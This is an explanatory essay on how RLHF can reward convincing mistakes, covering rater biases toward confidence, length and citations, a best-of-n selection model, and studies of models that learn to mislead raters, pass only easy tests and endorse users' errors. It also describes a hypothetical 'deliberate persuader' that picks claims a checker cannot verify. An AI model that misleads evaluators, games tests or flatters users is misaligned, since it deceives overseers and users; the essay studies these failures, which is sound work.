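# Can Better Human Raters Stop AI Training from Rewarding Convincing Mistakes? Expertise, Time, Fact-Checking Tools and Calibration

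## How human ratings train a model, and how a rater's mistake becomes the model's habit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers. It became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers still use it for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, such as explaining a diagnosis or judging how blunt to be with a nervous user. The people who judge the answers are called raters, and developers also use their judgments to evaluate finished models.

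Raters make mistakes, and some of these are systematic. Raters often approve wrong answers that sound confident or include plenty of supporting detail. Training on these approvals produces more answers of the same kind, so a model can get better at winning approval without getting better at the task. Improving the raters is an obvious response, but how much it can achieve depends on how training uses their ratings.

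### From a comparison to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, which OpenAI established in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT. The method starts with a language model that has learned to continue text from the internet. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", such a model may supply the name and then continue with unrelated text from web pages. Developers first train it on example dialogues until it answers questions as an assistant would, then use human ratings to train it further.

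A rater reads a prompt with two answers and marks which one is better. Many interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better"; early work at Anthropic used eight points. But developers usually train only on which answer the rater preferred, so a hesitant guess counts as much as a specialist's firm judgment, and the rater's reasons are left out.

The comparisons serve to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the same language model altered so that it outputs a single number, a score, for any answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r stands for the score:

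P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the rater should be equally likely to pick either. If answer A leads by one point, the rater should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, so each comparison raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth can affect the scores only through the raters' choices.

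In the last stage, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the score only approximates what people want and heavy optimization exposes its flaws. This stage doesn't require human raters. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the raters' comparisons, so the raters' choices still determine which answers the model learns to favor.

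RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward a model when a program confirms that its answer is right. Human ratings matter most for tasks that no program can check, where a rater's mistakes are also hardest to catch.

### Correct, approved, highly scored

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easily confused: whether an output is correct, how a human rater judges it, and what score the reward model gives it. Establishing correctness may take several experts with no time limit, while the rating typically comes from one person in a hurry. The reward model is an automatic imitation of the rater, and reinforcement learning optimizes only the reward model's score.

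A reward model's scores can differ from human ratings, as when it gives a high score to rambling text that any reader would reject. Developers have a fair chance of noticing this by reading the outputs. When raters misjudge whether an answer is correct, reading the outputs is not enough, because developers may make the same mistake.

To measure that second gap, Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers: two-option questions about long passages, and programming problems with an extensive set of tests. They trained 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and now old, and had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3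 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters judged correct, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness itself. Those models did improve at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from using a reward that imitated human judgment, not from reinforcement learning as such.

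### The path of one wrong answer

One reading question in that study asked whether redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which anyone may read without paying, would improve the publications or increase publishers' funds. The trained model wrongly chose the second answer and supported it with what looked like quotations, full of figures on what open access would add to the British, American and Australian economies. Wen and colleagues class the statistical evidence as fabricated. Even if the figures were accurate, a gain to a national economy would not show that publishers get more money. The rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

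In the study, that comment was part of an evaluation and had no further effect. Suppose instead that the same rater had been producing training data, and that the rival answer had picked the right option in two plain sentences. If the rater preferred the answer with the statistics, the training record would contain the prompt, with that answer marked as chosen and the correct one marked as rejected.

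Training the reward model on this record raises the score of the answer with the statistics. Because the same parameters score every text, it also tends to raise the scores of texts on other subjects that share the answer's style: quotations, precise figures and a firm opening. A single comparison has very little effect, and if the next rater prefers the plain answer, the two roughly cancel. Rating noise, the part of a rating that varies at random, cancels in this way, but a bias that many raters share does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about raters under sustained strain, whose preferences may all drift the same way. Their claim about strain is an untested hypothesis, but the statistical argument holds for any shared bias, including a preference for figures. More labels give a more precise estimate of the raters' average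 judgment, including any error they share.

During reinforcement learning, the language model then drafts several answers to a new question, perhaps about rents or school meals. Answers with figures tend to score higher, so the model starts to include figures more often. Some of these figures are made up, but they don't lower the score because the raters never marked answers down for made-up figures.

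The cycle may then repeat. Lambert explains that developers prefer comparisons of the current model's own outputs, so they collect them in batches as training proceeds; Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 such rounds. The next raters therefore see more answers with invented figures than the first raters did. Sometimes both answers in a pair contain them, so the rater rewards an invented figure whichever answer they choose.

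The result is a reinforced error, a mistake that becomes more frequent because raters approved outputs containing it. Not every question produces one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The study used publicly available reward models to score agreeing and correcting replies to questions in which the user pushed the model towards a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that endorsed the user's error scored higher on average. On most of the others, the same reward favoured correction. Shapira and colleagues stress that optimization amplifies whichever tendency is already present in the reward rather than creating it.

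### Blind selection and the deliberate persuader

A model can learn to mislead raters without aiming to influence them, because training keeps whatever they scored highly. In the programming half of Wen and colleagues' study, raters mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers built a reward that imitated this habit and passed any program that survived the two simplest tests available. After training, wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote, even when they failed much of the full set. They had also become harder to read. Selection is enough to explain these results, since training selected against programs that failed the simple tests but not against those whose errors the tests missed.

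A deliberate persuader is a model that chooses an output because it predicts that the rater will approve, whether or not the output is correct. For example, a model answering the open-access question might work out, before it writes, that the rater has three minutes and no way to check Australian research budgets, and cite those budgets for that reason. Blind selection could have produced the same sentence, word for word. Wen and colleagues call the effect they found "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it, which leaves open what, if anything, the model was aiming at.

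Researchers disagree about which kind of model to expect. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on an online forum for AI safety research, presents both the prediction that powerful models will come to pursue reward for its own sake and the view that reward merely "chisels" a collection of habits into them. Either would fit the same training record. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that the distinction still matters, because motives that produce identical behaviour in training can produce very different behaviour once circumstances change. For example, if a rater were given a library and an hour to check an answer, a model with a habit of citing figures would keep citing them, and the rater would catch the false ones. A model that was deliberately trying to persuade the rater, and knew about the library, would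 look for a claim that the library could not settle. This argument is theoretical, and the follow-up post concedes that its framework leaves out a model's own reflection on its aims, which might matter more than selection does.

### Who the raters are

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the comparison data for the most popular models. AI companies typically buy it from specialized vendors, and the raters get long written instructions on how to judge. A small contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. People who can rate advanced mathematics or code are in such demand that buyers have to book them weeks ahead. Elsewhere the work often goes through crowdwork platforms or contractors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that pay, training, screening and feedback all affect the quality of the labels.

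Ordinary users also rate answers. Chat products sometimes show two answers and ask which is better, or put a thumbs-up button under a single one. Some companies use these ratings for training, and others only for evaluation. Users are rating answers to their own questions, so their own misconceptions can affect the ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model trained on such ratings will be more sycophantic than one whose raters did not write the prompts. Some comparison data now comes from AI models too, but the leading companies do not publish how much.

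### Is a rating evidence or a preference?

A pharmacist would make a better rater than a crowd worker for some questions but not others. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks what raters contribute when they judge an output, and finds that developers rarely make this explicit. Raters may stand in for the designers, applying the company's wishes to cases the designers have no time to look at. They may give evidence about something. Or they may have a say simply as representatives of the public, as members of a legislature do.

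A model's statement about the dose of a medicine is right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, so a rating of it is evidence about a fact, and Coyne would choose raters who know the subject. Whether the model should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, so a rating of tone expresses a preference, and a pharmacist's preference counts no more than anyone else's. Offensiveness falls in between. On Coyne's account, whether a phrase is offensive depends on what a community thinks of it, so ratings are evidence here too, but a representative sample of people will usually serve better than a panel of specialists.

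Raters who compare two answers usually give a single vote that covers every quality at once. If a rater prefers a friendly answer with the wrong dose to a curt one with the right dose, nobody can tell from the record whether the rater chose it for its dose or its tone. Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong. Coyne recommends rating each quality separately, with different raters for each. This costs more, and someone must still decide how much a pleasant tone should weigh against an accurate dose.

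The distinction also affects how developers can check their raters. Agreement among raters is a reasonable sign of quality on factual questions, but not on matters of taste. Even on factual questions it can mislead, because a majority vote improves on a single rater only when most raters tend to be right. When most of them accept a wrong answer, adding more raters makes the wrong verdict look more certain. In one version of Wen and colleagues' reading task, the raters' error rate after RLHF was 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

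The four main remedies try to change how raters judge. Raters with domain expertise should recognize errors that a layperson cannot see. More time for each item should let raters check claims they would otherwise accept on a general impression. Fact-checking tools provide evidence from outside the answer, so raters no longer depend on what the answer includes. Training the raters, which includes calibrating them, is meant to stop them from treating confidence or length as a sign of correctness and to match how sure they are to how often they are right. Expertise and fact-checking can help only with questions of fact, not with questions of tone.

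## What raters reward besides correctness

A rating depends partly on whether an answer is right and partly on how it reads. The style weight, b, is how much a rating rises with a feature such as confidence or length when correctness stays the same. To measure it, researchers need answers in different styles and a reliable check of which ones are wrong, and few studies have both. Much of the evidence comes from votes on ordinary chatbot answers that nobody checked, so raters who seem to prefer long answers may partly prefer the extra content in them.

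### Confidence

One older study does include a check for confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked five language models for how-to guides, product descriptions and summaries of news articles, and changed the tone with an instruction that the raters never saw. They told the model to write cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", in one condition, and authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well, in another. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model in the cautious condition wrote that it knew little about the subject and described ordinary gin instead. In the assertive condition, the same model gave a recipe straight away.

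Crowd workers then marked the answers for errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken less than three minutes. Hosking and colleagues also carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

| Tone of the answer | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the authors' own check |
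|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers had the order backwards, reporting the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most. The error rate they reported was a little over half the authors' figure for the cautious answers and about an eleventh for the assertive ones. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, but that doesn't explain why the workers thought they contained more.

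Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation either. Anyone can see when an answer repeats itself, yet the workers marked repetition in 1.2% of the assertive answers, while the authors found it in 10.5%. Technical vocabulary, which might also pass for expertise, did not have the same effect on judgments of fact. Workers reported about as many factual errors in technical answers as in answers simple enough for a child, although the authors found fewer in the technical ones.

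Hosking and colleagues concede that their own check was not strictly unbiased, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for a slightly strict check to explain. They also left out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. The models are long out of date, but the finding is more about the readers than the models.

A separate group of workers scored the same answers for overall quality, and these scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). This is weaker evidence, because good answers may also come across as more assertive. An earlier experiment in the same paper provides stronger evidence. The researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question, having told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but its statements no less true, yet workers still marked it down for factual errors. Hosking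 and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of the whole answer and let it influence every other judgment. If so, Coyne's proposal to rate each quality separately will help less than hoped, since a rater who likes the tone may also rate the answer as accurate.

### How to read a coefficient

Most evidence on length and references comes from websites where people compare two models. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The operators rank the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that links a reward model's scores to raters' choices. Each model gets a strength, s, and the operators choose the strengths that best fit the votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they added a term for style, so as to correct the ranking for it:

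P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + b·z))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and b is the coefficient estimated from the votes. For length, LMSYS divide the difference by the total, (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), because 20 extra words change a 20-word answer far more than a 500-word one. They then rescale the result so that one unit of z is one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary gap between two answers.

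LMSYS estimated b at 0.249, where zero would mean that length makes no difference to the vote. When two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer should therefore win about 56% of the time, and one that is two units longer about 62%. The effect on any single vote is modest, but it always favors the longer answer.

Each coefficient depends on what else is in the formula. With length included, formatting hardly mattered: the coefficient was 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists also tend to be long, so the coefficient for lists then reflected the effect of length as well.

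The formula has no term for correctness. The strengths account for how good each model is on average, but not for whether it answered a particular question correctly. LMSYS give the example of a model writing out its steps on a reasoning question. The steps make the answer longer and also more likely to be right, so even if voters choose it because it is right, their votes raise the coefficient for length. The 0.249 figure therefore combines a preference for long answers with a preference for whatever long answers do better. The same objection applies to other features. Arena, which now runs the site, raises it in a later analysis of cheerful tone, since positive answers may also be better ones.

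### Length and references

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models that search the web and cite what they find. They collected about 12,000 votes over seven weeks from users in 136 countries. The table's last column gives an answer's chance of winning if it leads by one unit on a given feature and the two answers are otherwise evenly matched.

| Feature | Votes | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
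|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| Length | Search Arena, all questions | 0.33 | 58% |
| Length | Search Arena, factual lookups | 0.16 | 54% |
| Number of citations | Search Arena | 0.21 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | Search Arena, about 800 conversations | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | Search Arena, about 800 conversations | 0.27 | 57% |

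Length mattered less than half as much when people wanted a single fact. This would be expected if voters were partly rewarding useful content, since extra paragraphs are more useful in an analysis of nuclear power than in an answer about when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. If voters simply liked longer answers, the effect of length would be more similar across questions. Voters still favored longer answers to single-fact questions, though. Hosking's crowd workers also preferred longer answers, but only until the answers began to repeat themselves.

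Voters' preference for answers with citations is harder to justify. Miroyan and colleagues had an AI model split answers from about 800 conversations into separate claims, read the web page cited for each one, and decide whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. People checked some of these labels. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as supporting ones, while contradicting citations had no clear effect. Supporting citations would probably have done much better if voters had read the cited pages, so it looks as though many voters took the presence of a citation as a good sign without checking it.

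However, the analysis counts a citation as irrelevant even when the claim is true and only the link is badly chosen, so voters may have liked the claim itself. The irrelevant cases included loosely related pages and claims that went slightly beyond their source, as well as invented connections. Voters also paid some attention to sources, since answers that cited Wikipedia did a little worse than others, possibly because its articles are broad and often too old for a question about the news. Three experts who judged 100 of the same pairs agreed with the user 68% of the time when ties were excluded, compared with 50% for guessing, so voters were not choosing at random.

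Researchers seem to treat references differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed two sets of votes on answers to scientific questions. Voters in both could consult the cited sources. The larger set, SciArena, has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers. The other, ResearchQA, has only 169, all between the same two models. Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is low when an answer keeps citing the same one or two papers. In SciArena, answers were 1.8 points more likely to win for each standard deviation increase in citation diversity, and 3.5 points less likely for each standard deviation increase in the number of citations. In ResearchQA, they were 11.7 points more likely to win with greater diversity and 6.5 points less likely with more citations. ResearchQA voters also penalized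 answers by about 10 points when the citations did not match the reference list.

This looks like the opposite of Search Arena, where more citations went with more votes. The raters' expertise may explain the difference, but so may the variables each analysis held constant. If two answers have equally diverse citations and equally distinctive content, the one with more citations mostly cites the same papers again. Miroyan and colleagues did not hold diversity constant, so the extra citations in their data could bring in new sources. An expert and an ordinary user could therefore both like a wide range of sources and dislike clutter, and still produce coefficients for citation count with opposite signs.

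The effect of length differed between the two sets of expert votes. In ResearchQA, longer answers had a 21-point advantage per standard deviation, while in SciArena length had no reliable effect. Hou and colleagues attribute this to differences in the voters, the procedure and the answers on offer. A developer therefore can't assume that a length coefficient from a public website holds for a team of hired specialists, or that AI judges share the specialists' habits. On SciArena, the four AI judges in the study favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, and on ResearchQA they did not show the researchers' strong dislike of mismatched references.

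### What people say they want

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined whether people who favour long answers care less about accuracy. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how much various qualities of an AI answer mattered to them, on a scale from 0 to 100. Being factual and informative averaged 88.7, compared with 89.6 for being helpful and 69.8 for being creative. The participants then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

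Chen and colleagues compared ratings of answers to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest link to the ratings, although the opening survey never asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Closeness to the message's topic added 3.7 points, lists and headings added 1.9, and the language of refusals and disclaimers subtracted 2.1.

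People who said they cared more about a quality did not, on average, give noticeably more weight to the feature the researchers used to measure it. But some of these features were poor measures. To measure how factual and informative an answer was, for example, the researchers counted its numbers and capitalized words, and nobody checked whether it was true.

When Chen and colleagues instead measured each quality by how other participants perceived it, people who cared more about a quality did give relatively higher ratings to models that others had found strong in it. Raters seem to reward what they say they want, at least as far as they can perceive it. But participants found longer answers more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference. A rater who gives a long answer a high mark may therefore sincerely believe they are rewarding accuracy,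 and reminding them that accuracy comes first would not change much.

People had more insight into how they weighed concrete features such as length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the comments came from earlier conversations. PRISM limited the length of answers, and the median was 57 words. When answers are that short, a longer one may well tell the reader more, so the 5.6 points may partly reflect useful content rather than padding.

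### Trust in wrong answers

Neither these ratings nor the website votes show that people preferred errors, because nobody recorded which answers were wrong. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues did record accuracy when they studied how laypeople judge medical answers of different quality, in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). They had given the details in a 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. The researchers had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had already asked doctors on a telemedicine site. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In three experiments, 300 laypeople then saw a selection of the doctors' and the model's answers.

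In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the second, participants who did not know the source rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they were about as likely to follow the advice in the low-accuracy answers, some of which was potentially harmful.

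One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. The model said surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. The model's answer is misleading even though it sounds suitably careful, and someone without medical training has little reason to prefer the doctor's.

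Length does not explain these results, since the three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words and did not differ significantly. Polish might explain them, because participants found the model's answers easier to understand, and some of the doctors' replies are hasty and full of typing errors. But Shekar and colleagues did not vary the style on purpose, so this is a guess. The "low accuracy" label also includes answers that most of the physicians marked only as "maybe" accurate, and some of those may have been incomplete rather than wrong. The study shows that laypeople's trust did not fall to match the physicians' doubts, but not that they liked the answers because of their flaws.

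### Why the habit is reasonable elsewhere

Readers usually cannot observe accuracy directly. Psychology's lens model of judgment, which Chen and colleagues apply to AI answers, holds that people infer hidden qualities from visible cues, such as length, references and a confident tone. These cues are often informative when the writer is a person, because someone who knows a subject well usually has more to say about it, can name sources and does not hesitate.

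The confidence heuristic is the tendency to treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. In a 2004 study by the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone, people compared two financial advisers who estimated how likely various shares were to rise. One adviser's estimates were well calibrated, and the other's were too extreme. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought that adviser was more knowledgeable.

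Trusting confidence was a mistake in the experiment, but it need not be in ordinary life, where speakers often suffer for being confidently wrong. Suppose a mechanic ends up one unit of business ahead when a customer believes a confident diagnosis, but nine units behind if the customer discovers it was wrong. If every mistake comes to light and p is the chance that the diagnosis is right, the mechanic benefits on average from sounding sure only when p − 9(1 − p) is greater than zero, or p is above 90%. If the mechanic sounds sure only in those cases, customers who trust the confident diagnoses will usually be right to do so.

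If customers discover only one mistake in ten, a wrong but confident diagnosis earns the mechanic one unit nine times out of ten and loses him nine units the other time, which averages to zero. He no longer loses anything on average by sounding sure, however little he knows, so customers can't use his confidence to judge whether he is right.

Hosking and colleagues made their models sound like experts with a one-sentence instruction, without giving them any new information. A model can also produce a plausible citation as easily as any other text, whereas a scholar who cites a paper has normally had to find it and risks embarrassment if a colleague looks it up. Length is just as easy for a model to produce, even when what it writes is wrong. In RLHF, a model is penalized for unearned confidence only if a rater notices the mistake and marks the answer down, but the crowd workers who could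 use Google and Wikipedia missed most of the mistakes in assertive answers.

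## How selection on ratings strengthens a rater's bias

On Chatbot Arena, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the votes instead of 50%. Training can turn this weak preference into a large change in a model's answers because it repeatedly selects the highest-rated ones. The size of the change, and whether it makes answers less correct, depend on how much raters care about style, how noisy their ratings are, and whether answers in the favoured style also tend to be correct.

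### The best of sixteen

The simplest way to select on ratings is to let the language model write several answers to each question, keep the one with the highest rating, and train the model on the answers kept. This is best-of-n selection, where n is the number of answers per question. Suppose that an answer's rating, R, has three parts:

R = q + b·s + e

Here q is how correct the answer is, and s is how strongly it shows some feature of style, such as confidence. Both have a variance of 1 across the model's answers, so one unit is an ordinary gap between two answers. The rater's style weight is b, and a rater with a b of 1 weighs style as much as correctness. The rating noise, e, averages zero.

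Selection keeps the answer with the highest R, which may not have the highest q. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the highest of 16 is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for computing this expected maximum, E[max], exactly. E[max] grows slowly with the number of answers, from 0.56 for two to 1.03 for four and 2.51 for a hundred.

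The kept answer owes its lead partly to correctness, partly to style and partly to luck. With normal distributions, each point of lead in R brings on average Cov(q, R) / Var(R) points of correctness, where the covariance in the numerator measures how closely q and R move together. If ρ is the correlation between correctness and style, that covariance is 1 + bρ. The lead itself is E[max] standard deviations of R, so the expected gains are:

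gain in correctness = E[max] · (1 + bρ) / SD(R)

gain in style = E[max] · (b + ρ) / SD(R)

SD(R) = √(1 + b² + 2bρ + variance of e)

With 16 answers per question, the formulas give these results:

| Style weight b | Noise SD | Correlation ρ | Change in correctness | Change in style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.02 | +1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +1.18 | +0.59 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.18 | +1.18 |
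| 2 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.19 | +1.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.21 | +1.46 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.6 | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| 0 | 1 | +0.6 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.6 | +1.38 | +1.38 |

If a rater weighs style and correctness equally and the two are unrelated, selection makes the answers 1.02 units more correct and makes them sound more confident by the same amount. The model improves, but the added confidence is unwarranted.

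Halving the style weight raises the gain in correctness to 1.18 and cuts the gain in style to 0.59. Halving the noise raises both gains to 1.18. A developer who measured only accuracy could not tell the two remedies apart, although halving the noise inflates style twice as much as halving the style weight.

Halving the noise takes about four independent raters per answer, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. It may take more in practice because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, people who rate under the same conditions may make correlated mistakes. Adding raters does not remove a preference for confident answers that the raters share.

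Selection does the most damage when the style raters favour is associated with error. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, assertive answers contained factual errors about twice as often as cautious ones, so confidence and correctness were negatively correlated across those answers. If the correlation is −0.6 and the style weight is 2, selection lowers correctness by 0.19 units. If the style weight is 1, selection raises it by 0.53. At this correlation, selection lowers correctness whenever the style weight, b, is above 1/0.6, or about 1.67, however noisy the raters are. Above that threshold, steadier raters make the loss slightly larger. With a style weight of 2, halving the noise increases it from 0.19 to 0.21.

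A positive correlation has the opposite effect. When longer answers are more often right, a rater who prefers length is using some real information about correctness. With a correlation of +0.6, selection by a rater who ignores style raises correctness by 1.25, compared with 1.38 for a rater with a style weight of 1. Training raters to disregard a feature can therefore reduce accuracy somewhat if the feature is a good sign of quality in the answers they see.

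Still, when style is uninformative or misleading, a remedy works under blind selection if it lowers b, which it can do without making raters like style any less. Suppose a specialist notices errors twice as readily as a layperson but likes confidence just as much, so that R = 2q + s + e. Dividing by two leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged and gives q + 0.5s + 0.5e. Relative to correctness, the style weight and the noise have both halved. Selection now raises correctness by 1.44 and style by 0.72.

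### From sixteen answers to a training run

These numbers are illustrations, since the true b and ρ for a given group of raters are mostly unknown. The calculation also assumes that ratings are normally distributed and that the same style weight applies to every answer. In practice, a rater may prefer longer answers only up to a point.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that does not assume a normal distribution. Let U be an answer's rank by reward among everything the language model might write, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Best-of-n selection changes the frequency of any trait by n times the covariance between the trait and U^(n−1). With 16 answers to choose from, an answer at the 95th percentile becomes about seven times as likely to be the model's output, and a median answer is almost never chosen. So a trait becomes more common if it is over-represented near the top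 of the ranking.

Reinforcement learning follows a similar rule, except that an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward. If rewards are normally distributed and the developer fixes how far the language model may drift from its starting point, the two gain formulas above still hold, but a constant that depends on that limit replaces 1.77.

If scores are not normally distributed, stronger optimization can reverse an effect as well as enlarge it. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which replies that correct a user's mistake score higher on average, but a few replies that endorse it have extreme scores. Weak optimization then makes the model more honest, while strong optimization makes it more sycophantic. They also show that selection can do little to strengthen a bias if the model already gives the same reply to a question almost every time, because there are few different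 replies to choose between.

They tested the prediction by applying best-of-n selection to a different language model's answers. Larger values of n produced more sycophancy on questions where the reward model had scored agreeing with the user's error above correcting it, and less where it had scored correction higher. This is good evidence that the direction of a reward model's bias predicts whether selection will increase or reduce sycophancy, but the experiment measured bias in finished reward models and did not vary the raters whose judgements trained them.

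A developer can also lower the style weight after collecting the ratings. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. LMSYS similarly corrects its rankings for length. But the penalty requires an automatic way to detect agreement, and training would then favour answers that endorse the false belief in ways the detector misses, such as by choosing which facts to mention.

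The gain formulas also assume that changing the rater does not change the supply of answers. This is reasonable for blind selection within a single round. But a deliberate persuader could respond to a less impressionable rater by writing different answers, and the rater's lower style weight for confidence would not show how well those answers persuaded the rater.

### Real raters, before and after training

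The best-known test of this effect on real raters is still a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, which used timed reading and programming tasks. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). Few later studies have measured people's judgments of the same tasks both before and after RLHF.

The two versions of the reading task used different reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

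| Task and source of the reward | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not simply reflect a shift towards harder mistakes. In programming, correctness barely changed and the raters' error rate rose by about as much as their approval rate, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

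Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two reading versions and for 90% of those in programming, so a handful of gullible raters cannot explain the results. The researchers had also screened the raters, and dropped ten of the 45 readers they first hired, mainly for low accuracy or for agreeing with whatever the model argued. The raters tried at least as hard when they judged the trained model's work. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

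In the programming task, raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). Two raters' verdicts on the same program correlated only slightly more strongly with each other (0.63). In the rating formula, passing easy tests was a feature with a large weight of its own, and incorrect programs could have it.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to "predict and hack" the tests people would write, but blind selection would explain the results equally well. Evidence that people were misled is not enough to establish what a model aims to do. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make the related complaint that much of the research describing AI misbehaviour in human terms needs stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on it.

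### A reward model without the story

The experiment has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward as a first step in building on the study. As in the original study, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models, which were meant to answer questions about a story, gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

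When they read the code, they found that the language model had received only about the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and classified 88.6% of the shortened training stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models had received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, so they could score an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

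If the reward model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, q drops out of the rating formula and the reward becomes b·s + e. Training then raises the style score s, and correctness changes only to the extent that it correlates with style. We should therefore expect approval to grow while accuracy stays flat, as Wen and colleagues reported, even if the raters whose judgments the reward model imitates are quite good at spotting errors.

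The programming task had milder flaws. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions at 384 tokens and limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the length limit on programs rewarded dense code, which would be another reason the trained model's programs were harder to read.

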